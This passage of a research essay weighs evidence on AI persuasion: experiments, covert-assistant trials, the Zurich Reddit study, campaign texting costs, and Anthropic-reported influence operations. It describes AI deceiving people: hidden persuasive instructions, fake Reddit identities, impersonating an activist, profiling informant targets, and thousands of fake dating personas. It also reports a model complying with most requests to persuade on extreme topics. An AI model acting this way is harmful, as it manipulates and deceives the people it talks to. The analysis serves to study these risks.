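A 100-point scale cannot show a heavy tail in the strict sense, where a few extreme cases make up a large share of the total, even if everyone's individual effect is measured perfectly. If the average effect is 9.4 points and nobody can move more than 100, the most affected 1% of people can account for at most 1 ÷ 9.4, or about 11%, of the total change, far below the 70% share in Budak and colleagues' figures on exposure to Russian posts. If AI persuasion has a heavy tail in this sense, it must be in the consequences of persuasion, which have no such limit.

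The ends of the scale can hide smaller effects too. In Lin and colleagues' US experiment, the pro-Trump chatbot raised the stated likelihood of voting, relative to the pro-Harris chatbot, by 4.0 points among Trump supporters who started below 100, but by only 0.8 points among those who started at 100. People already at the maximum can't report becoming more determined, even if they have. An extremist who rates a belief at 100 before and after a conversation may have become much more willing to act on it.

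### How rare an effect could go unseen?

If researchers could reliably recognize an extreme reaction and found none among the 3,996 participants in Costello and colleagues' four experiments, the rate could still be above zero. With a true rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − *p*)³⁹⁹⁶, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.00075, or one in 1,300. The result would therefore be compatible with a rate that high at the usual 95% confidence level. If 100 million people had such a conversation, that rate would mean about 75,000 extreme reactions.

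A convenient approximation is to divide three by the number of people observed.

| People observed, with no extreme reaction | Highest rate still compatible with the result | Cases per 100 million people |
|---|---|---|
| 550 | 1 in 180 | 540,000 |
| 3,996 | 1 in 1,300 | 75,000 |
| 76,977 | 1 in 26,000 | 3,900 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. They are also too low for the actual experiments. Only about half of Costello and colleagues' participants heard the case for a conspiracy theory, so the limit for that kind of conversation would be closer to one in 670. Hackenburg and colleagues' total of 76,977 includes control groups and people who took part more than once.

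The limits are weaker still if extreme reactions occur only in a vulnerable minority. If 1% of the 3,996 participants belonged to that minority, that is about 40 people. Finding no extreme reactions among 40 people is compatible with a rate as high as 7% within the minority.

### People and topics outside the experiments

The calculation also holds only if participants resemble the population, and the people most likely to react badly may rarely take part. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited English-fluent adults who had signed up for paid online studies, and required them to pass a short writing test and agree to a possible conversation with an AI. These precautions are sensible, but someone in a mental health crisis is less likely to join a survey panel, pass the test and finish the study.

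The choice of topics narrows the evidence further. Hackenburg and colleagues removed issues they considered inappropriate, and three institutional review bodies approved the research. Because such reviews protect participants, no one can directly test whether an AI could persuade someone to join a terrorist group.

On these subjects, researchers test whether models will try to persuade, not whether they succeed. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, measures this with its Attempt-to-Persuade Eval. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports results from February 2026 for three recent models. On plainly harmful topics, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade in fewer than 10% of cases. Gemini 3 Pro complied with about 90% of requests, but this fell to 25% when the researchers used a setting that made it reason for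 longer.

Kowal and colleagues state that nobody can ethically test how well such persuasion works on real people. They infer that it could sometimes succeed, because AI has changed minds about conspiracy theories, vaccination and voting. That is reasonable evidence that success is possible, but weak evidence of how often it would happen. Resistance to a proposal to harm someone may be very different from resistance to a new argument about climate policy.

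They also point to a statistical problem in Google's own tests. Gemini 3 Pro's estimated odds of reversing someone's opinion were more than twice those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the estimates were too uncertain to establish a difference. The tests can't reliably measure a rare outcome, because they couldn't confirm even a doubling in a fairly common one.

### Signs of psychosis among ChatGPT users

AI companies can observe far more people than any experiment, including people who would never join one. In October 2025, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which describes changes it had made to ChatGPT with advice from more than 170 mental health experts and estimates how many users seemed to be in distress.

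About 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users, so that is about 560,000 people. The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025) reports that the signs appeared in about 0.01% of messages. The estimates cover conversations of any length, so they don't show whether long ones are riskier. They also don't count delusions separately.

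These figures measure prevalence, so they are not evidence that ChatGPT causes psychosis or mania. Some of its users would have these conditions in any given week even if they had never used a chatbot. The conversations might make their condition worse, help them or have no effect. The count is also sensitive to detection errors. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged just one ordinary message in 10,000, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.01%.

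At the estimated rate of 0.07%, a random sample of 3,996 ChatGPT users would include only about three such people, even if they were as willing as anyone else to take part in an experiment.

*"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study of clinical records at a large medical centre, where 61% of the patients with "AI psychosis" were in their first episode of psychosis. The researchers suggest that such people may be especially vulnerable to chatbots that validate distorted beliefs. Whether 61% is high depends on how common first episodes were among the centre's other patients with psychosis. But if the researchers are right, excluding people with a known diagnosis from an experiment would not remove everyone at risk, because someone in a first episode may not have a diagnosis yet.

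The suspected mechanism also differs from the one in persuasion experiments, where a chatbot argues for a position the researchers chose. A chatbot that validates a delusion strengthens a belief the person already held, and it can do so without being instructed to persuade. To test whether this makes people worse, a company could randomly assign users to an existing version of its chatbot or to one designed to agree less readily, then compare how many in each group later showed signs of psychosis. With hundreds of thousands of users in each group, the study could detect effects too rare for any survey panel to detect.

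## What happens when people are not paid to have the conversation?

When people choose what to discuss with an AI, its attempts to persuade them have a much smaller average effect, because they rarely hear a full argument for its position. Most of the experiments described so far paid people to take part in a persuasive conversation, so they don't show how often such conversations happen in ordinary life.

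### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the most direct test, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an assistant like ChatGPT, with web search and voice conversations, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About one in 1,100 enrolled. For the first four weeks, everyone used an ordinary version of the assistant and earned small payments for tasks such as planning a trip. People who already used another AI could import their preferences from it. Over those four weeks, average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5.

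The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to different conditions for eight weeks. For 1,422 of them, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions attached. It was supposed to add a sentence or two when a conversation touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or poverty, at most once per conversation. The other 1,738 people kept the ordinary assistant. During the final survey, 632 of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

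Participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations with the assistant, but they could talk about whatever they liked and didn't have to discuss basic income. Velez and colleagues chose that policy because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it comes up naturally in everyday conversations about money and work. Both features should have made covert persuasion easier.

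| Effect toward the AI's side | Covert assistant, eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations (95% interval) | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no item | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert assistant. Both results come from the same pool of people answering the same questions, so differences between samples can't explain the gap. The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. It is statistically significant only on the one-sided test the researchers had registered in advance, which tests only for movement toward the AI's position. The weekly surveys detected no effect at any point and no sign of one building up.

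### Why the covert effect was so small

The assistant had few chances to raise the subject. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the topic of basic income, but only a third had done so after five weeks. They then added an economics story to the platform's daily news digest and home-page suggestions for conversations about money and the economy. Everyone saw these additions, whichever assistant they had. Even so, 40% of the covert group never encountered the topic, and the assistant mentioned it in only about 3.4% of their conversations.

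Low exposure explains only part of the gap, though. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who heard the assistant argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. The researchers divided the 0.034 effect by 0.51, which gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations for hearing the argument. They didn't use the 60% of people who encountered the topic because some mentions were neutral or hedged. Their calculation assumes that the instruction had no effect on anyone who didn't hear the argument. If everyone had heard it, the average effect would roughly have doubled, but it would still have been less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

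The covert argument was also brief. In a typical covert conversation that mentioned basic income, the sentences naming it came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who heard the assistant argue its side heard it in about 2.7 conversations on average, or roughly 150 words over eight weeks. They could also ignore a passing remark in an answer about something else, whereas people in the open conversation had to respond to the argument.

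Timing probably matters too. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation within minutes, but many people in the covert group had last heard about basic income days or weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had given the AI an opening to raise the subject in the day before the final survey, the effect adjusted for exposure was 0.14, twice the overall figure. These people weren't randomly selected, so the comparison is only suggestive.

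Velez and colleagues cancelled a planned later survey because the covert effect was so small. Nobody knows how much of the open conversation's effect lasted, but an earlier pilot on the same platform gives some indication. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with an assistant secretly instructed either to emphasize social media's benefits for mental health or to give a balanced account. The biased assistant moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect fell to 0.10 after three weeks, and by about nine weeks it was 0.03 and no longer detectable. The pilot also shows that a hidden instruction can change opinions when people have a reason to discuss the topic.

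Velez and colleagues also report that the effect was no larger for people who were expected to give the assistant more chances to raise basic income. The researchers estimated this from each person's conversations before the covert phase. During the covert phase, the top third had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third. The lack of a larger effect is weak evidence that repetition doesn't help, because if every such conversation had the same small effect, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations further than the bottom third, which is too little for this experiment to detect.

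A company could instruct its assistant to argue more often or more forcefully, but users might notice. Even with the restrained version, people in the covert group were slightly more likely to think the assistant was biased (by about 0.12 standard deviations) and trying to persuade them (by about 0.13). They were also less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend, by 0.11 standard deviations. They sent about as many messages as everyone else, but they had to keep talking to the assistant to earn their weekly payment. The experiment therefore can't show how many would have stopped using it if they weren't being paid.

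Most political subjects would offer even fewer openings. On the researchers' platform, 1.8% of conversations were about economic problems, 0.3% were about immigration, and 0.04% were about abortion. The researchers also cite an Anthropic analysis of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. Roughly 0.5% were about elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a recommendation on how to vote. These requests are rare, but the people making them have invited the AI to influence a decision they are about to make.

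### Strong reactions that the experiment could have missed

The small average effect only loosely limits how many people the covert assistant could have moved a long way. If nobody moved away from the assistant's position, an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale means that at most 2.5% of people moved two points or more. At the top of the uncertainty interval, the limit is about 5%. Only about 590 people who completed the final survey had heard the assistant argue its side. Even if none of them reacted strongly, the true rate of strong reactions among such people could be as high as one in 200.

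The instruction was also a poor way to produce rare, very large effects, because the assistant was supposed to treat everyone alike and drop the subject after a sentence or two. Someone who wanted to overturn a few people's beliefs would more likely have the assistant say nothing about the subject to most users and argue at length with the few who seemed receptive. The average effect would then be close to zero, and most users would notice nothing. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent audits could catch covert persuasion by checking whether a chatbot starts giving more political answers to the same questions. That should work for an instruction that applies to everyone, but auditors could miss one that took effect only with certain people.

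Other features of the experiment probably raised the average in some ways and lowered it in others. Payment and the added economics stories increased exposure, and opinions about a more familiar policy would probably have been harder to move. But participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them wary. The researchers also relied only on instructions and did not train the models to be more persuasive.

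### A secret experiment on Reddit

Some people seek out arguments against their own views. On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. If a reply persuades them to reconsider or modify their view, they award it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI-powered accounts to reply to 1,061 posts. Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, reports results for the 478 posts that remained after deletions.

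The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the AI. The generic version received only the post. The personalized version also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another language model had guessed from up to 100 of the person's earlier posts and comments. The third version was GPT-4o trained on past comments that had earned a delta. For every post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, and a language model chose the best in a knockout tournament.

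| Who wrote the reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized AI | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic AI | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human commenters | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The personalized version did only about one percentage point better than the generic one, which could easily be chance. This fits the small gains from personalization in paid experiments, but each version had only about 160 posts, and the model may have guessed wrong about people.

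The AI's lead over humans is much larger, but the researchers didn't randomize that comparison. Some human comments are hasty, whereas the AI posted the best of 16 attempts. For a more demanding comparison, the researchers looked at users who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment. The personalized AI had a higher success rate than about 99% of them. Deletions are another concern, because more than half of the posts dropped out of the analysis. If none of those posts had led to a delta and deletions affected all three versions equally, the personalized AI's rate would fall to about 8%, still well above the human rate.

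A delta doesn't show how far someone's opinion moved. In one discussion quoted in the abstract, a person who wanted higher pay for teachers of hard-to-staff subjects awarded a delta after agreeing that all teachers should earn more. The person's view changed, but it wasn't overturned. People on this forum have also said they are open to persuasion, so 18% is a poor guide to how often the AI would persuade other people.

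Some of the AI's success may have come from the false identities it used. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Invented personal experience can make an argument harder to dismiss, and its use was central to the ethical objections. The forum's users had also not agreed to take part in an experiment or to let a model infer their personal characteristics.

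The forum's moderators filed an ethics complaint. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, the researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify the study. The moderators replied that the risks could be studied without experimenting on people who hadn't consented. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval but gave the principal investigator a warning.

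The university told 404 Media that its ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that the committee's decisions weren't binding (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Reddit banned the accounts. The technology news site The Decoder reported that the researchers decided not to publish their results, and that moderators had feared publication would encourage similar experiments. Without a full paper, outsiders can't check details such as whether deletions differed between the three versions.

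### How many voters reply to a campaign's chatbot?

Political campaigns have to reach people who haven't asked for an argument. In the 2026 US midterm elections, a growing number of campaigns used AI to hold text conversations with voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. A person almost always wrote and sent the first message, and the AI took over if the voter replied.

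The best documented case is the Wisconsin Supreme Court election in April 2026. Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, used an AI assistant from the company Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. In its opening text, the assistant disclosed that it was a virtual assistant and offered to answer questions about Taylor's record. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received texts and more than 10,000 responded, a little under 1% (*Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026). KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* describes the responses as more than 10,000 conversations in less than three weeks, but neither account reports how long the conversations lasted.

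Other companies report similar or somewhat higher uptake. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR (*Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*) that 5% to 10% of people reply to its texts and that 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. At those rates, between one person in 200 and one in 50 has a long conversation. Vector's 2.5 million texts in 2026 had led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations by July, or about 1% of texts. The texting company Subtext advertises a peak response rate of 4.77% for an AI product, which it calls nearly five times the industry standard. That would put the standard at about 1%. All these figures come from organisations promoting the technology, so they are unlikely to be too low.

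A low reply rate greatly reduces the average effect. Suppose each of 10,000 people in Wisconsin had a conversation as effective as the open one about basic income, which raised support for the AI's side by 21 percentage points. The program would have gained about 2,100 supporters, or one for every 520 people it texted. This estimate is optimistic, because opinions on basic income are unusually easy to change and some replies were probably very short. Taylor won by a large margin, but without a randomly chosen group of voters who received no texts, the result doesn't show whether the chatbot changed any votes.

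The few who do reply may also differ from the people in paid experiments. Santalucia reports that some people talk to Vector's chatbot for hours, compared with nine minutes in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Exposure to campaign chatbots is therefore probably heavy-tailed, with most recipients having no conversation and a few having a very long one. To find out whether the longest conversations drastically change some people, researchers would need to follow up separately with those who chose to have them and find a suitable comparison group.

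### What people think of AI outreach

Campaigns may also lose goodwill by using AI. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to name a political issue that mattered to them. Each person then read a description of a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and wanted to talk about it. The researchers randomized whether the campaign would use a human or an AI chatbot, and whether it wanted to share information or change the person's mind. The table shows how much each feature changed average ratings on seven-point scales.

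| Rating | AI instead of human, US | AI instead of human, UK | Persuasion instead of information, US | Persuasion instead of information, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | 0.02 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.18 (not significant) | −0.23 |
| Threat to one's freedom | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Acceptability | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| Positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
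| Wish to avoid future campaign contact | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Negative view of the organisation | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

People disapproved of AI outreach and thought less of the organisations behind it, but they weren't less willing to take part. A campaign could find that its chatbot gets as many replies as volunteers would, and not notice that it is annoying the people who don't reply. The researchers had predicted that people would object more strongly to persuasion when an AI was doing it, but the results didn't support this. In the UK, the penalties for using AI and for trying to persuade partly overlapped.

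These participants judged an imagined encounter, and stated willingness predicts behaviour poorly. Average willingness was near the middle of the scale, at 3.6 out of 7 in the US and 3.8 in the UK, whereas about 1% of people replied in Wisconsin. The ratings are better evidence of how voters might react to learning that a campaign uses AI. Campaigns will find it harder to hide their use of AI, since California and North Dakota already require them to disclose a virtual assistant in the first message.

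Telling people they are talking to an AI doesn't necessarily deter everyone. The co-founder of Convos told Campaigns & Elections, in *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, that some people seem to have longer conversations when they know this, though this is an anecdote from someone selling the product. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found some support for the idea in the UK, where the more people said they avoided political conversations, the more willing they were to talk with an AI relative to a human. The US estimate was in the same direction but not statistically significant. AI outreach might therefore reach some people who would never discuss politics with a canvasser.

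## What does it cost to change one mind, and whom does that make worth targeting?

On current evidence, changing one person's mind with a chatbot costs tens to hundreds of dollars. Almost all of that money goes on getting people to talk to the chatbot, and the conversation itself costs a few cents. An actor who can reach people cheaply can therefore afford attempts that will nearly always fail, which is the main economic reason to expect rare, very large effects to happen more often.

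### The cost of one lasting change

Cost per lasting change = cost per contact ÷ (share who converse × share changed by the conversation × share of the change that lasts)

Suppose a campaign sends texts at 5 cents each. One person in 100 replies, the conversation changes the minds of one in ten of those who reply, and a third of those changes last. The campaign then needs 100 × 10 × 3 = 3,000 texts for each lasting change, which cost $150. Halving any one of the three rates doubles the cost of each lasting change.

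This is the price of an average success, not of a drastic change of mind or of persuading someone with unusual influence.

### Chatbots against advertisements

Chen and colleagues based their estimate of $48 to $74 per persuaded voter on three ways of recruiting people to talk to a chatbot. They bought ads on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat, bought others that offered $1 for chatting, and calculated what the same conversation would cost on Prolific. They assumed that each conversation would raise support by about 5 percentage points, which is how much of the initial 13-point gain remained after five weeks in their first immigration experiment. Their estimates therefore already allow for some fading.

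| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta users | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta users offered $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific participants | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

The chatbot looks cheaper than the video ad only because of how Chen and colleagues adjusted the ad's effect. In their experiment, the two were about equally persuasive, but participants had to watch the ad, and people on YouTube can look away. The researchers asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the ad's effect would remain on YouTube. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. Chen and colleagues used the 1% and assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect.

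With the median answer, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. The chatbot is cheaper only if advertisements keep less than about 2% of their effect. Chen and colleagues had reasons for their pessimism, since real campaigns usually persuade very few people and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. They also acknowledge that their estimate of the chatbot's effect may be too high, because Prolific participants engaged with it more than people recruited through Meta did. People who answer a chatbot are at least attentive, so it makes sense to reduce its estimated effect by less than an advertisement's, but not reducing it at all is generous. They later found that chatbots had about one and a half times the effect of a video, but that difference is too small to reverse the cost comparison.

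Chen and colleagues conclude that exposure is the main limit on AI persuasion. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid Meta advertisement, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the US, and talking to all of them would yield about 5,500 votes. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and yield about 21,000 votes.

Chen and colleagues' own figures don't entirely support the view that advertising is easier to scale, though. If half of American adults saw the paid Meta advertisement and responded at the same rate, the chatbot would gain about 57,000 votes, more than the YouTube campaign. But this estimate assumes that the response rate among 8,253 people would hold for 130 million. The researchers also suspect that people responded unusually well because a university had placed the advertisements.

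### The Wisconsin texts as an illustration

A similar calculation is possible for a real campaign, the AI texting campaign in the 2026 Wisconsin Supreme Court election. By the highest reported count, it held 21,316 conversations for $84,000, or about $3.94 each. Chen and colleagues paid a similar amount per conversation with unpaid Meta users.

Nobody measured whether the Wisconsin conversations changed anyone's mind, so the table uses assumed effects of 2 and 10 percentage points. A third of the change is assumed to last, as it did in some of the one-month follow-ups.

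| Assumed effect of a conversation | Cost per immediate change | Cost per lasting change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | $197 | $591 |
| 10 percentage points | $39 | $118 |

The number of conversations is also uncertain. With the lower count of about 10,000, which Deseret News (2026) also gives, each conversation would cost about $8.40, and every figure in the table would roughly double. If only 14% of the change lasted, as in the five-to-ten-month follow-up on British policy opinions, a lasting change would cost about seven times as much as an immediate one.

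### AI makes talking cheap, but not getting someone to talk

In the unpaid Meta test, Chen and colleagues spent $3.68 per conversation. About 5 cents of that went to running the language model, and the rest went to advertising. If the model had been free, the cost per persuaded voter would have fallen from $74 to $73.

The 5-cent cost of a conversation is falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. An older Epoch AI analysis found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold depending on the level of performance, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 5- to 10-fold. These are prices for answering test questions, which may not track the price of persuasion exactly. But even at the slowest rate, a 5-cent conversation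 would cost a penny a year later.

The cost of getting voters' attention isn't falling in the same way. The Working Families Party's *WFP Memo* (2025) reported before the previous year's Wisconsin court election that the party's canvassers and callers had held more than 25,605 one-on-one conversations with voters, more than even the highest count for the AI campaign a year later. The party had made 661,330 attempts, about 26 for each conversation, whereas the AI campaign texted at least 50 people for each one. A text costs much less than a knock on a door, so AI may still have been the cheaper method. But the number of conversations in Wisconsin was limited by how many people replied, not by how many conversations a model can hold at once.

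Cheap conversation could make it harder to get voters' attention. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, which helps Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that political texting used to work until campaigns overused it. If every campaign can answer every reply, campaigns have a reason to send more texts, and voters have more reason to ignore them.

In Chen and colleagues' test, offering people $1 cut the advertising cost per conversation from $3.63 to $0.94, and the savings more than covered the payments. But this works on people who will give a few minutes for a dollar, which excludes most people whose decisions matter a great deal.

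### The argument from many cheap attempts

For a rare, very large effect, the cost per average voter matters less than the cost of one serious attempt on one person. An attempt is worth making when the chance of success multiplied by the value of success exceeds the cost. If the chance is one in 10,000 and an attempt costs £300, success has to be worth more than £3 million. If an attempt costs £10, it only has to be worth more than £100,000, so many more people become worth targeting.

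Those two costs are roughly the prices of ten hours of conversation with a human and with an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues paid elite debaters £30 an hour before bonuses, so ten hours would cost £300. Ten hours with the professional canvassers, at £140 an hour, would cost £1,400.

Ten hours of conversation with the AI would cost about $14, or roughly £10, if the cost rises in line with the number of words. Ten hours is about 43 conversations of the typical 14 minutes. The AI wrote roughly 1,800 words per conversation, six or seven times as much as Chen and colleagues' chatbot wrote for 5 cents. One continuous conversation would cost somewhat more, because a model generally has to process the earlier text again with each reply, but falling prices reduce the cost.

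Suppose an actor has £30,000 and each attempt to change someone's mind has a one-in-10,000 chance of success, a figure invented for illustration. The number of people the actor can expect to persuade depends heavily on what it costs to get each target to talk at all.

| Cost of getting each target to talk | Attempts with a human persuader | Chance of at least one success | Attempts with an AI | Chance of at least one success |
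|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 1.0% | 3,000 | 26% |
| £200 | 60 | 0.6% | 142 | 1.4% |
| £5,000 | 5 | 0.05% | 5 | 0.05% |

AI makes a very unlikely outcome plausible when reaching people is free, but makes no difference when it costs £5,000 per person. The argument is therefore strongest for people who are easy to reach and whose actions could have large effects, such as a junior employee with access to secrets, a lonely person close to violence or a relative of someone powerful. It is much weaker for a head of government, who is hard to reach.

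AI may also lower the cost of finding such people. According to CBS News, the chatbots that campaigns use record what voters care about. A campaign could use short conversations to choose whom to engage in longer ones. The table assumes that every target is equally promising. In practice, an actor with a human persuader would start with the 100 best prospects, while an actor with AI would soon run out of good ones and have to target weaker ones. Sorting people cheaply partly offsets that disadvantage.

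### Objections to the argument

Important people are busy and hard to reach. An official's messages may go through staff, and many communication platforms verify their users' identities. Hackenburg and colleagues list such barriers among the reasons a very persuasive AI might have limited influence. Even the 14 minutes of a typical experiment would be hard to get from such people, and the ten hours in the example would be much harder.

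Important people may also know more about the subject. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. This modest difference suggests that knowledge alone doesn't protect people from AI persuasion any better than from human persuasion. But an energy minister knows far more about energy policy than a well-informed survey participant does, and has a professional reason to distrust a stranger who brings it up.

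Other people also try to influence the same target. If both sides of a dispute have persuasive AI, their efforts may partly cancel out, and corrections can reverse a new belief. Counterarguments and corrections protect people better in an election, where opponents can see most of the campaign, than in a private conversation that nobody else knows about. An operation that persuades someone to keep the conversation secret avoids most rebuttals, although the target's existing knowledge and relationships still make persuasion harder.

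Detection is a larger problem for someone who makes thousands of attempts than for someone who makes five. Suppose one target in 1,000 reports the approach, and a single report ends the operation. If each attempt has a one-in-10,000 chance of success, the chance of succeeding before the first report is about one in 11. But an AI can hold the conversations at the same time, so the operation might finish before anyone acts on a report. Losing an account may not stop the operation either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a producer of fake news in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts.

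The most basic objection is that nobody knows the chance of success, because no experiment has tried to persuade guarded, high-value targets. Instead of one in 10,000, the chance could be one in 100 for some people and one in ten billion for others. Making many attempts helps only if the chance is above zero and failures are at least partly independent. If 3,000 people all refuse for the same reason, such as an unwillingness to discuss their work with strangers, 3,000 attempts are little more likely to succeed than one.

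These objections are good reasons to doubt that cheap dialogue gives anyone reliable control over powerful people. They are less reassuring about actors who don't care whom they persuade. Someone who wants a particular minister to change a particular policy has to overcome that minister's defences, while someone who wants a document leaked from a large organisation only has to persuade the least careful of its thousands of employees.

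### AI conversations in real influence operations

Anthropic's report covers misuse of its Claude models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the nine influence operations it describes, the operators used Claude to plan campaigns and write articles or posts. A few cases in the report involved conversations with real people.

In one case, operators linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group, impersonated a real activist. They had Claude read about 8,400 of the activist's Telegram posts to copy his style, then used Claude to hold live political conversations with his contacts inside Iran. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts didn't realize an AI was involved. The operators also analyzed about 52,000 messages from these conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people, and sent a made-up news headline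 to more than 30 contacts at once.

By impersonating the activist, the operators could reach people who already knew him and had reason to answer. Campaigns pay heavily to get people to talk, but here it probably cost very little. The activist's contacts also trusted him, whereas participants in persuasion experiments have no such trust in the strangers trying to persuade them.

An AI posing as a human has to write at human speed and length, however, because 300 words sent within a second won't pass for an activist typing on a phone. Under those limits, AI was no more persuasive than coached debaters. A covert AI may therefore lose much of its lead over skilled people, though it would still be far cheaper. The false identity itself may not make the arguments more convincing. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, a chatbot that called itself human had the same effect as one that called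 itself an AI, but it posed as a stranger rather than a friend.

Another operation, which Anthropic considers aligned with the Chinese government, tried to recruit informants in Syria who might have access to Uyghur units that had joined the new Syrian army. The operator collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, and used Claude to identify people who were under financial stress, separated from their families or disillusioned with their cause. Claude also scored how approachable they were, wrote messages in Syrian Arabic, translated the replies and advised the operator during the conversations. The operation offered some targets money for information, so even a successful recruitment wouldn't show that the arguments had persuaded anyone.

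This case is the closest to the argument from cheap attempts, because the operator was looking for a few useful people among many. It also shows one source of the savings, since a person who didn't speak Arabic could run an operation that would otherwise have needed a translator and specialist staff. Claude refused several requests, including one for covert interrogation and one to create fake identities on a large scale.

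The largest case was commercial fraud by a China-based company that ran more than 20 dating apps, on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people. In two weeks of April 2026, these personas sent about 2.4 million messages to at least 25,000 users, or more than 90 per user. Users paid to keep the conversations going. The company also hired real people for video calls, which Claude couldn't make, to convince users that the apps were genuine.

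The dating apps show that an operator can sustain long individual conversations with tens of thousands of people at once, and that users will willingly give their attention when the AI offers something they want. Some users told the personas about serious illness or acute distress. An operator with political aims could use the same method to find and befriend vulnerable people, though Anthropic doesn't report that this operator had such aims.

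Anthropic reports no measured effect on anyone's beliefs in these cases. It can see what operators ask Claude to do, but not what happens after the material leaves its platform. It found that most of the influence content drew little or no genuine engagement, and that the widest reach came through established state media, such as radio and television. These findings mainly concern published content, so they are weak evidence about private conversations, which could matter without reaching a wide audience.

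The company also chose these cases because they were notable or new, so they don't show how common such operations are. An operation that ran its own copy of an openly available model would not appear in any AI company's records. To learn whether the private conversations worked, investigators would need to find the people on the other end and compare what they believed and did afterwards with what similar people the operators never contacted believed and did.
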